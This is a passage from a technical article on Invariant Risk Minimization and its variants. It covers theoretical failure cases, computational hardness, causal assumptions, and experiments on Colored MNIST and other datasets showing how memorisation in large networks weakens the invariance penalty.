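The theorem implies that fewer than 3 in 10¹³ training inputs fall outside the balls. The gradient penalty is roughly proportional to the square of this fraction, so it is negligible for any realistic λ. Telling the false predictor apart from the invariant one would take at least trillions of training examples.

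In a test environment whose spurious means lie 30 units from every training mean, a typical input is √(30² + 1,000) ≈ 44 units from each training mean. This puts it outside all the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious features also point towards the wrong label strongly enough, the error rate is close to or above 97.5%. Adding training environments does not prevent this unless the balls cover the places where test inputs fall. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would also do well with such coverage, and they extend the result to V-REx and similar penalties.

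The theorem concerns test inputs that look unlike the training inputs, so it does not apply to every kind of reversal. If a test environment exactly reverses one training environment, a test input with label +1 looks like a training input with label −1. It then falls inside a ball, where the predictor uses only invariant features. Colored MNIST has such a test environment, since its red and green digits all look like training images and only their labels differ.

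The theorem also proves only that a bad predictor exists, not that training would find it. In the example with 1,000 features, the bad predictor may have a lower penalised loss than the invariant one, but the difference is far too small to influence gradient descent. Which of the two a network resembles then depends on how it extrapolates from the training data, which the theorem does not address. If a network has learned to ignore the background in a million photographs, something would have to make it use the background in the next one, though nothing in the penalty prevents this.

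Almost any method that evaluates a flexible model only on its training inputs would fail on a similar construction. The theorem is therefore less of an argument against IRM in particular, but it does give reason to doubt that invariance in training guarantees good extrapolation.

### When the exact solution is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result for non-linear representations. They split the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and allow every environment in which the distribution of Y given X₁ stays the same. X₂ may have any relation to the label. They then show that every solution of the original IRM problem minimises the worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

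1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training data cover all possible values of X₁.
3. The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
4. For regression, the density of Y given X₁ is continuous. For classification, at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

The main step of the proof shows that a representation invariant across all environments can depend only on X₁. Suppose instead that its output changes when X₂ switches between two values, a and b, while X₁ stays fixed. One permitted environment has X₂ = a when the label is positive and X₂ = b when it is negative, and another has the opposite pattern. The same output then indicates a positive label in one environment and a negative label in the other, so the representation is not invariant.

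Conditions 2 and 3 require that the data show how the label depends on X₁ over its whole range and that the network have enough capacity to represent X₁. Condition 4 holds on Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, but fails in the cow example if the animal's shape always determines the label.

Condition 1 assumes what is in doubt. The example with means (2, 1) and (1, 2) meets the other three conditions but violates this one, and IRM fails on it. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found general conditions on the training environments that guarantee Condition 1 in their setting. They also assume that the original problem is solved exactly and do not analyse IRMv1, so their result does not conflict with the false predictor built from balls. Gaussian training data occasionally fall outside the balls, so that predictor is not exactly invariant, but its IRMv1 penalty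 is too small to distinguish it from an invariant one.

### How hard the search is

Even when the environments identify the right answer, finding it can take too long. Gu and colleagues prove that, in the linear problem with two environments, it is NP-hard just to decide whether any subset of the input variables has the same non-zero regression weights in both environments. This holds even if the analyst knows every covariance exactly. An algorithm that always solved this problem in a time that grows only as a power of the number of variables would also solve a large class of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

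The proof translates 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a search for an invariant subset. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies them all. Seven of the eight true/false combinations of a clause's three letters satisfy it. The translation creates one input variable for each of those seven, plus one extra variable for the whole problem, so a list of 100 clauses becomes a regression with 701 inputs.

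In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated, and every regression weight is 1. Gu and colleagues choose the covariances in the second environment so that the weights stay at 1 only for subsets that contain the extra variable and one combination from each clause, with no combinations contradicting each other. An invariant subset therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

The problem remains hard, under a slightly weaker definition of hardness, even when at most one invariant subset exists. Finding an approximate answer is also hard in the worst case. Sparse regression, the search for a small set of useful variables, differs because fast methods still give reasonably accurate predictions, even though choosing the best set is also NP-hard.

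These are worst-case results about data designed to encode a logic puzzle, so real hospital data may be far easier. They also concern subsets of given variables, so they do not directly show how hard it is to learn invariant features from images. But they imply that no fast method can find invariant variables in every case where the environments contain enough information.

With extra assumptions, a fast method exists. If the causes of Y are uncorrelated with each other, the analyst can check each variable separately and doesn't have to search through subsets. Gu and colleagues turn this idea into a penalty. After scaling each input to have a mean square of 1 in the pooled data, their method minimises

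½ · (average squared error) + γ · Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the weight on input j, and wⱼ measures how much the best prediction from that input alone varies between environments. Setting γ = 0 gives ERM. The objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. It can also remove a spurious variable completely, whereas IRMv1 only shrinks its weight.

In Example 1, w is zero for X₁ and about 0.061 for X₂. Once γ reaches about 44, the method predicts from X₁ alone. This threshold doesn't depend on the units of the label, unlike a suitable λ for IRMv1. If the causes of Y are correlated, the weight on a true cause considered by itself can also vary between environments. The analyst then has to examine larger subsets, and the amount of computation rises steeply with their size.

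The method still needs the right environments. In the example where s is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other, the best prediction from each variable alone is the same in both environments, so both penalties are zero and the method gives the ERM solution for every γ. Changing this requires data from a third environment with a different s.

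## When the invariant predictor is not the causal one

More environments can rule out a predictor that is invariant only by coincidence. But even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and any number of environments, an invariant predictor might not use the direct causes of the label.

Whether this matters depends on the goal. Someone who wants to recover causes needs to know what would happen to the label if an input were changed by hand. Someone who wants to predict well under shift only needs a low risk in new environments. The equivalence that Arjovsky and colleagues state joins the two goals, because across all valid interventions the invariant predictor, the causal predictor and the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk coincide. With the environments that people actually have, this depends on five premises:

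1. The environments disturb every input that is an effect of the label.
2. No hidden variable influences both the label and its causes.
3. The mechanism that produces the label is the same in every environment.
4. The division into environments does not depend on a consequence of the label.
5. The inputs include the label's direct causes.

A small causal graph is enough to break each one. In the first three examples below, every variable has mean zero and every noise term has variance 1.

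### An effect that no environment disturbs

In the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is Y plus noise. X₁ could be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of an illness and X₂ a blood marker. Suppose the hospitals differ only in how much exposure varies among their patients.

The best prediction from both inputs is then ½X₁ + ½X₂ in every hospital, so it is invariant. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. IRM therefore selects it, as ERM does, and adding more hospitals of the same kind would not change the result.

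This is the right choice for prediction as long as the marker keeps its relation to the illness. If exposure has variance 1 and a new laboratory reports the marker on a reversed scale, so that X₂ is −Y plus noise, the error rises to 3.5, while the error from using X₁ alone stays at 1. Even without such a change, the predictor is wrong about causes, since a drug that lowered the marker would not make anyone healthier.

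Invariant Causal Prediction, the subset test of Peters and colleagues, is better at finding the cause here. Two subsets pass the test, X₁ alone and X₁ with X₂, and their intersection is X₁. IRM instead keeps the invariant predictor with the lowest risk, which suits prediction more than causal discovery.

### A hidden common cause

Now let a hidden variable H influence both X₁ and Y. Wealth, for example, may affect both how much people exercise and how healthy they are:

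- X₁ ← kH + noise
- Y ← X₁ + H + noise

One more unit of exercise always improves health by one unit. But exercise also carries information about wealth, so the best weight on X₁ is 1 + k/(k² + 1). The weight is 1.5 in an environment where k = 1 and 1 where k = 0.

X₁ is a direct cause with a constant effect, yet no single weight is optimal in both environments, so the only linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint is the constant zero. V-REx does better. With a large penalty weight, it chooses the causal weight of 1, which gives a risk of 2 in both environments. The only other weight that equalises the risks is 3, which gives a risk of 6. A weight of 1 is also best for prediction if k could take any value, because the risk of any other weight grows without limit as k does.

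If k were 1 everywhere, the invariant weight would be 1.5. That would be the right weight for forecasting the health of people who choose how much to exercise, but not for forecasting the effect of an exercise programme.

### A label whose mechanism changes

Suppose a treatment X₁ helps patients in one population and harms them in another, so that recovery Y is X₁ plus noise in the first and −X₁ plus noise in the second. X₁ has variance 1 in both. A symptom score X₂ is Y plus noise.

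Y has variance 2 in both populations, so the best prediction from X₂ alone is ⅔X₂ in both, with an error of 0.67. This predictor is the IRM solution. It uses only X₂, an effect of Y, and leaves out Y's only cause, because here the effect has the stable relation to Y. It also predicts well in a third population with a different response to the treatment, provided that Y has the same variance and the symptom score still reflects recovery in the same way.

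The definition of a valid intervention excludes cases where the expected value of Y given its causes changes. Real data can violate this condition without anyone noticing, for instance when two hospitals use different thresholds for the same diagnosis.

### Environments that depend on the label

Arjovsky and colleagues warn that when a dataset has no natural environments, creating them by splitting the data on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find.

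For example, suppose half of all patients have a risk factor. The illness affects 75% of patients with the factor and 25% of those without it. Staff send 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones to intensive care and the rest to an ordinary ward, and an analyst treats the two wards as separate environments. Among patients with the risk factor, the share who are ill is 96% in intensive care and 25% in the ordinary ward. The causal predictor therefore fails the invariance test, although the illness has the same causes in both groups of patients.

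If the ward is also an input, a predictor that uses both the ward and the risk factor counts as invariant, because the definition of invariance applies only to feature values that the environments share, and here they share none. IRM then returns the same predictor as ERM.

Splitting on the risk factor would have left its relation to the illness intact. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that reweighting the data according to some of the inputs preserves the distribution of the label given any set of features that includes those inputs. Their Cramér–von Mises penalty measures how much a predictor's expected squared error varies with its prediction. The synthetic environments behind it are safe by this result, because they reweight the data only by the prediction being tested.

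### A label that causes its features

In much of perception, the label causes the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms or an animal produces an image of itself. If no input causes the label, the equivalence between invariant and causal predictors implies that only a constant predictor is invariant across all valid interventions.

A useful predictor can still be invariant across a narrower set of environments. In the classification model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the label generates all the features, so even the invariant features are effects of the label.

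But a stable effect may also fail the IRM condition. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in every hospital. If 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 50% in another, a positive result means a 50% chance of illness in the first and 90% in the second. The chance of illness given the result differs between the hospitals even though the mechanism from illness to test result is the same.

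The IRM paper ends with a dialogue in which two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma, debate whether image classification is one of these cases. Irma recalls a lecture by the causality researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, who argued that recognising MNIST digits is anticausal because the digit the writer had in mind causes the pixels. Eric disagrees, because a classifier learns to predict the labels that human annotators gave after looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. Annotation projects also often use several people per image to make the labels nearly deterministic. If annotators everywhere follow the same process, the relation between pixels and label is stable.

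Irma accepts this and concludes that it explains why ERM works so well in supervised learning. She adds that other labels do not come from the input, such as a biopsy result that a classifier has to predict from an X-ray of the same patient.

Both students can be right, because they are discussing different labels. The digit a writer intended causes the pixels, which in turn cause the digit an annotator reports. Which case applies to a given dataset therefore depends on how its labels were obtained. Irma expects invariance to help most with labels like the biopsy result, but the causal argument for IRM is weakest there, because the image contains effects of the tumour and none of its causes.

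### When the invariant features settle the label

Eric also says that ERM is especially useful when some predictor makes no errors, because that predictor is optimal in every environment. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that this same case is a problem for IRM.

Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once these features are known. For example, an animal's shape is fully informative if it always determines the label. Otherwise the features are partially informative, like the digit's shape in Colored MNIST, where colour gives extra information about which labels were flipped. They argue that invariant features are fully informative in most datasets with human labels. An exception is when an object is blurred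 and annotators identify it from its background.

Their example has two input bits. The invariant bit x₁ equals the label, and the spurious bit x₂ agrees with x₁ more than half of the time, by an amount that varies between environments. Consider a classifier that answers 1 when

x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.95 ≥ 0.

The classifier is right for all four combinations of the bits, so it makes no errors in any environment. No other classifier can do better, so this one satisfies the IRM constraint when performance is measured by error rate, however many environments there are. The same is true for any weight on x₂ between −1 and 1, if the threshold changes to match.

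Relying on x₂ does no harm as long as the inputs stay within the combinations seen in training. But suppose x₂ measures greenness and a new environment has x₂ = 2, greener than any before. When x₁ is 0, the score is 0.85, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and IRM can fail this way when the spurious features take new values.

New values of the invariant features are an even bigger problem. If a gap separates the two classes in training, many boundaries through the gap fit the data equally well, and no algorithm can reliably label a new example that falls inside it. Linear regression is easier in this respect, because a linear function fitted in one region also determines the values everywhere else.

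One response uses the information bottleneck, a principle that favours representations that keep only what is needed to predict the label. Among invariant predictors with low enough risk, it chooses the one whose output has the least entropy, a measure of how much the output varies. If the two binary features agree 90% of the time, keeping both takes 1.47 bits of entropy, while keeping either one takes 1 bit. Only x₁ predicts the label without error on its own.

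Entropy is hard to optimise, so the practical method, IB-IRM, instead adds a penalty on the variance of the output, γ·Var(Φ), to the IRMv1 objective for each environment.

To see why this helps, suppose both bits are coded as −1 and +1, and every training example must be at least 1 from the decision boundary. Using x₁ alone with a weight of 1 gives an output variance of 1. Adding a weight of 0.5 on x₂ would require a weight of 1.5 on x₁ to keep that distance when the bits disagree, and the variance would rise to 3.7.

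The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance penalty. If the label depends on two invariant bits together, and a single spurious bit predicts it better, low entropy favours the spurious bit. Ahuja and colleagues therefore compared IB-IRM with IB-ERM, which has the variance term but no invariance penalty:

| Test accuracy | Invariant features | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
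| Colored MNIST, original | Partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, label depends only on the digit | Fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | Assumed fully informative | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO photographs | Assumed fully informative | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two versions of Colored MNIST match the theory. On the photographs, IB-ERM performs best and the invariance penalty seems to hurt performance. In a synthetic version of the cow problem, IB-IRM made no errors with three environments but had a 43% error rate with six. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which kind of features a problem has, but these results show that it can lose most of the benefit of the variance term, perhaps because the extra weight γ is hard to tune.

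None of this requires the invariant features to be causes. The theory for fully informative features is about prediction, so it applies equally if an animal's shape is an effect of its species.

### Letting the data choose the invariance

The diagnostic test fails the IRM condition but satisfies a different one, and nobody may know in advance which condition suits a problem. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method, SaCRL, that chooses among three conditions during training. Each belongs to a different causal graph:

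| Graph | What has to be the same in every environment | The diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label causes the features | Distribution of the features given the label | Holds: 90% of ill and 10% of healthy people test positive |
| Confounded descendant: features cause the label, and a hidden variable affects those features | Distribution of the label given the features | Fails: 50% and 90% of positives are ill |
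| Confounded outcome: some features are causes and others effects, and a hidden variable affects both the label and its effects | Distribution of the features | Fails: 18% and 50% of people test positive |

For each condition, SaCRL computes a violation Vₖ, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when the condition holds. It then adds λ times a soft minimum of the three violations to the training loss:

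−(1/β) · log Σₖ exp(−βVₖ).

With a large β, this is close to the smallest violation, so training mainly enforces the condition that the features come closest to satisfying. β starts small so that all three conditions affect training while the early estimates are noisy. The idea is that features would have to discard information about the label to satisfy a wrong condition, but not to satisfy the right one.

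The guarantees assume that one of the three graphs is correct, that the environments vary enough to test each condition, and that the data contain no independence beyond what the graph implies. On simulated data with three environments, SaCRL identified the correct graph in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples and at least 95% with 5,000, but its choice of graph was unstable with two environments. SaCRL was right in 75% to 95% of runs on data simulated from published networks of medical and biological variables.

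Neither identifying the correct graph nor assuming it from the start guaranteed good predictions. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL usually chose the anticausal graph, which Behnam and Wang consider correct because the label determines the colour. Its test accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. All three are worse than guessing and far below the original IRM result, even though Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by test accuracy. A method that enforced the anticausal condition from the start reached only 10.3%.

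By contrast, on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, SaCRL averaged 64.3% accuracy and ERM 62.2%, again with the weight chosen on test data, but a statistical test rejected all three conditions for every choice of training environments. The selected graph also depended on which style was left out. If one graph had generated all the images, it would not change when the sketches are removed, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the method found the causal structure.

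### Recovering the causal function from one distribution

The Cramér–von Mises penalty needs no environments, so it offers a way to find causes even when nothing disturbs the effects of the label. Yang and colleagues prove that as λ grows, the learned predictor can converge only to the causal function g₀ if two conditions hold:

1. The label is Y = g₀(X) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of g₀(X).
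2. Every predictor with constant expected squared error is uncorrelated with ε.

The argument is short. A large λ leaves only predictors with constant expected squared error, and g₀ is one of them. For any other such predictor g, the second condition removes the cross term from the risk:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[ε²] + E[(g₀(X) − g(X))²].

The risk is therefore lowest when g equals g₀.

The second condition matters most, and nobody can check it from a single distribution. It can fail when a hidden variable affects both the label and some of the inputs, because a predictor that uses those inputs may have constant error and still be correlated with the noise. Yang and colleagues provide a statistical test, but it only checks whether the error is constant. If the conditions do not hold, the limit is the predictor with the lowest risk among those with constant error, which may not be causal.

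With several real environments, the second condition can be replaced by the requirement that every predictor other than g₀ have non-constant error in at least one environment. For linear predictors and jointly Gaussian data with mean zero, the expected squared error is constant exactly when E[fY] = E[f²], which is also when the IRMv1 penalty is zero. In the pollution example with Gaussian variables, ½X₁ + ½X₂ therefore has constant expected squared error in every hospital, and the new penalty is no better than the IRMv1 penalty at finding the cause.

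The shape of the noise can make it possible to identify the cause. In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, Y was 2X₁ plus noise with two separate peaks, and X₂ was half of Y plus similar noise. With λ set to one million and data from only one environment, the method put nearly all its weight on X₁, the cause of Y. Its squared error was about 4.0 in training and under three changes to X₂. ERM's error was 2.9 in training and between 8.9 and 13.9 after the changes.

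A harder simulation used a neural network and inputs that mixed the cause with the effect. The next table gives the learned function's distance from g₀ and its squared error with and without a shift. The causal function has an error of about 1 throughout.

| λ | Distance from the causal function | Error without a shift | Error under the worst of three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5.01 |
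| 100 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 4.08 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 3.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.64 |

Penalty weights of 100 and 500 bring the learned function closest to the causal function g₀, but a weight of 5,000 gives the best predictions under the worst shift. At 5,000, the learned function is almost as far from g₀ as the ERM solution is, yet its worst error is less than half that of the ERM solution. Yang and colleagues suggest that even g₀ has a small positive penalty in a finite sample, so a very large penalty weight λ can favour another function with a lower penalty. Their theory suggests that λ should grow roughly with the square root of the sample size, but they have no rule for choosing its value from the data.

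## Why the penalty loses its grip in large networks

IRM's last premise is that training reaches the invariant solution. Training can fail by getting stuck at a constant output, but a large network can also fail by fitting its training data too well. Once it has memorised every training label, the penalty is close to zero whichever features the network uses.

### How memorisation removes the penalty

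Code the label y as +1 or −1, and let f be the network's output for an example. The margin m = y·f is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Multiplying the output by w and differentiating at w = 1 gives

−m/(1 + eᵐ).

IRMv1 averages these derivatives over each environment and squares the result.

For a good invariant predictor, the average derivative is zero because the derivatives for right and wrong predictions cancel. On Colored MNIST, a network that uses only shape and assigns 75% probability to its answer has a margin of 1.10 when it is right and −1.10 when it is wrong. The corresponding derivatives are −0.275 and +0.824, so three right answers cancel one wrong one.

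A network that has memorised its training labels predicts every one correctly, so the examples' derivatives don't cancel, but each is tiny. The next table assumes that every training example has the same margin.

| Margin | Loss | Size of the derivative | Penalty with λ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 112 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

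At a margin of 20, the loss and the weighted penalty together are about 2 × 10⁻⁹, whereas the shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.56. The penalty weight λ would have to exceed 3 × 10¹⁴ for the shape-only predictor to have the lower total. A large λ can even worsen the problem. Beyond a margin of about 1.3, the derivative shrinks as the margin grows, so the easiest way for the network to reduce the penalty is to become more confident.

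Neither the loss nor the penalty depends on how the network fits the data. On Colored MNIST, one network could use shape and memorise the 25% of images whose labels don't match their shape, while another could use colour and memorise only 15%. Training probably finds the second network more easily, but that network fails when the link between colour and label reverses.

In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result. A predictor with zero loss on every training example solves the original IRM problem as measured on the training data, because no other classifier can do better in any environment. It also minimises the V-REx objective, since all the risks are zero. Unlike the non-linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the result needs no specially constructed predictor, but it does need a finite sample, because no network could memorise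 unlimited data with noisy labels. The full title of *Malign Overfitting* (2022) states a stronger conclusion, that fitting every training example can provably preclude invariance.

Yoshida and Slavakis bound the penalty when the training loss is low but not zero. If the training risks add up to at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the derivative changes with w. They conclude that similar environments are dangerous, because a spurious feature can then give a low loss in all of them. But the bound only matters when the loss is very low. With δ = 0.1 and L = 1, it allows a penalty of 0.2 in each environment, or 20,000 after multiplying by a λ of 100,000.

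### Larger networks and smaller datasets

Lin and colleagues observed the effect by training networks on Colored MNIST with ERM and measuring an invariance penalty without applying it. They used 10,000 or 20,000 images and networks with 64 to 1,024 units per hidden layer. The penalty rose while a network was learning colour, then fell to zero as it memorised the data. At that point, changing an image's colour could still change the prediction for 60% to 70% of test images. The penalty vanished sooner in larger networks and with fewer images.

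Training with the penalty only partly prevented this. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties still fell to zero, while 20% to 40% of test predictions continued to depend on colour. The next table shows test accuracy with reversed colours for networks with 390 units per layer, the width in the original experiment.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | Greyscale network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
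| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

Between the first row and the last, IRMv1 loses 41 points but the greyscale network loses only 8, so 5,000 images are enough to learn a good deal about shape. Widening the layers from 64 to 1,024 units, with 10,000 images, also reduced V-REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%.

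Ordinary remedies for overfitting were not enough. Lin and colleagues trained IRMv1 on 10,000 images with different amounts of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.001 | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.01 | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 50.4% |

Without memorising labels, a network can reach at most 85% accuracy from colour and shape, so the first two networks must have memorised some. Stronger weight decay prevents this, but test accuracy is then no better than guessing. Early stopping raised the best result to just 50.7%.

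IRMv1 can also need a lot of data when the model is too small to memorise the training examples. In a linear regression with four weights, IRMv1's squared error in the test environment rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500, while an oracle's error stayed near 1. Noise in the estimated penalty is a likely cause.

A large network does not always fail. Yoshida and Slavakis trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11.7 million weights, on the full Colored MNIST dataset. IRMv1 reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for a network with 0.3 million weights. They set λ to one million and selected models with data from the test environment, so the result shows what is possible under favourable conditions. How much the network has memorised its data probably matters more than how many weights it has.

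### Variations on Colored MNIST

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) changed one property of Colored MNIST at a time. Their networks had 256 units per hidden layer, and they normally set λ to 10,000 after the first 100 steps.

Removing the label noise made ERM more accurate than IRMv1 on the test set, at 92.7% against 91.0%. IRMv1 also needed 10,000 training steps instead of the usual 500. Choe and colleagues suggest that the difference in colour between the environments was too small compared with the strong relation between shape and label. The vanishing derivative could also explain the result, because both networks classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, which left few examples to produce a penalty. A greyscale network reached 97.9% test accuracy, so colour was still lowering the accuracy of both networks.

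The training environments also had to differ enough. With colour wrong 20% of the time on average, IRMv1 beat guessing once the error rates in the two environments were at least 5 points apart, and its accuracy approached the greyscale network's as the gap widened. Using more environments within the same range of error rates did not help. With rates between 10% and 30%, accuracy was 70.1% with two environments and 68.4% with ten.

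Another variation gave the two environments different amounts of label noise, which made shape unstable too, while the error rates of colour stayed 10 points apart. With a 5-point difference in label noise, IRMv1 still reached 70.4%. At 10 points, when shape and colour were equally unstable, it was close to guessing, and beyond that it moved towards ERM. IRMv1 therefore seems to favour whichever feature varies less between environments, even if that feature is not perfectly invariant.

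The penalty worked less well with more classes. When Choe and colleagues divided the digits into more classes, each with its own colour, IRMv1's test accuracy fell to 62.0% with five classes and 58.6% with ten, while the greyscale network stayed near 72%. IRMv1's training accuracy was 82% to 83%, above the 75% that shape alone allows, so the networks were still using colour or memorising labels.

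They also tried the design on text, ending each sentence in a sentiment dataset with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The punctuation predicted the label in training, and this correlation was reversed in the test environment. ERM was 30.4% accurate there and IRMv1 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained on unaltered sentences. But the network was small and used averaged word vectors, and they chose the hyperparameters using data with the reversed correlation. The experiment shows that the penalty can work on text, but it doesn't establish whether the penalty works in large language models.

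### Features that identify the environment

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that does not require memorisation. If the features reveal which environment an example comes from, as with the two hospital wards, the environments share no feature values, so there is nothing to compare under the IRM condition.

They built a version of Colored MNIST with this weakness. In the first training environment 90% of the images have label 1, and in the second only 10% do. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first environment and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. The number ρ is the share of images that have the usual colour for their label and environment.

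A predictor given the environment as an input could assign label 1 a probability of 90% in the first environment and 10% in the second. Its probabilities would be correct on average in both, so its gradient penalty would be zero, and it would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a predictor that uses shape. Colour is an imperfect guide to the environment, but at ρ = 0.9 a green training image comes from the first environment 94% of the time.

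To address this, Guo and colleagues add a second penalty on differences in the feature distribution across environments, computed separately for each label. The table shows test accuracy for the version that computes this penalty using a second network trained to predict the environment.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
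| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRMv1 with matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Greyscale network | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

Adding the matching penalty to IRMv1 gains 12 to 13 points at the two lower values of ρ but nothing at 0.9. Balancing the labels within each environment did not fix IRMv1 either. Matching would also reject the causal variable in Example 1, as do other methods that match features within each label.

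### Repairs to the penalty and the network

Bayesian IRM aims directly at overfitting. Instead of a single classifier on top of the features, it uses a probability distribution over classifiers, which is wider when the data leave more uncertainty. It estimates one distribution, q, from the pooled data and another, qᵉ, from each environment. The penalty for environment e is

E[log-likelihood of the data in e under a classifier from qᵉ] − E[the same under a classifier from q].

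If an environment's own classifiers fit its data better than the shared ones do, the features are probably not invariant. To save time, the method obtains each environment's distribution of classifiers, qᵉ, by moving the mean of the shared distribution, q, one gradient step. It also uses the same random draws for both distributions, so most of the sampling noise cancels. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18.

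Bayesian IRM improves on IRMv1 most when data are scarce, by 31 points with 10,000 Colored MNIST images but only 2.5 with 50,000. Its accuracy also fell less as the layers widened, from 67.4% with 64 units to 63.5% with 1,024 when trained on 10,000 images. On a harder dataset, where each image combines a photograph with a digit as the spurious feature, Bayesian IRM reached 59.3% and IRMv1 51.3%, both far below an oracle's 83.7%. Lin and colleagues prove that invariant features make the new penalty vanish as the sample grows, but not that a vanishing penalty guarantees invariant features.

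A simpler change is to train on smaller batches. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that most experiments on Colored MNIST had used all the training data at every step. Ramé and colleagues report that the original batch size was 25,000, half the dataset. With batches of 1,024, the average accuracy of seven methods rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and IRMv1's from 67.1% to 68.3%. This is probably because the random variation between small batches helps training escape poor local minima. Techniques designed to improve large-batch training helped less.

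These accuracies are averages over 19 test environments, in which colour is wrong between 5% and 95% of the time. Smaller batches narrowed the gap between the best and worst environments from 3.4 points to 2.0 for IRMv1, and from 8.8 to 1.7 for IRM games. A single test environment can give a misleading ranking. With large batches, IRM games beat Fishr and IRMv1 in the usual reversed environment but came last of the three when colour was wrong less than 40% of the time.

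Even with small batches, nearly every method lost accuracy when Zhang, Sharma and colleagues widened the layers beyond 390 units. Above 800 units, the three best were Bayesian IRM, a sparse version of IRM, and their own method, BLOC-IRM. BLOC-IRM trains a classifier for each environment, averages them, and penalises the gradient of each environment's risk at the average. It beat IRMv1 by about two points on two synthetic image datasets. But in Yoshida and Slavakis's ResNet-18 experiments, it averaged four points lower than IRMv1 across four datasets.

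Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced the sparse version in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*. They write that large networks are easier to train but also overfit, which harms IRM far more than ERM. Their method keeps the large network and learns a random mask that filters out spurious features during training. They report gains of up to 29% over earlier methods, but Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found an advantage of only half a point over IRMv1 on Colored MNIST at the standard width.

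A search for a sparse subnetwork also has to find an unbiased one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, note that even a heavily biased network can contain an unbiased subnetwork, but that existing searches usually rely on data from outside the training environments, which may not be available. *RELand* (2023), which uses IRM to estimate landmine risk, avoids the search by starting with a compact model.

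Yoshida and Slavakis designed two extrapolated penalties, v-IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1, to compensate for similarity between environments. They tested the penalties on a regression with five causes and five effects of the label, using two environments that differ in the scale e of some of the noise. They measured the mean squared error of the weights on the causes, which would be 1 if all of these weights were zero.

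| Values of e in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

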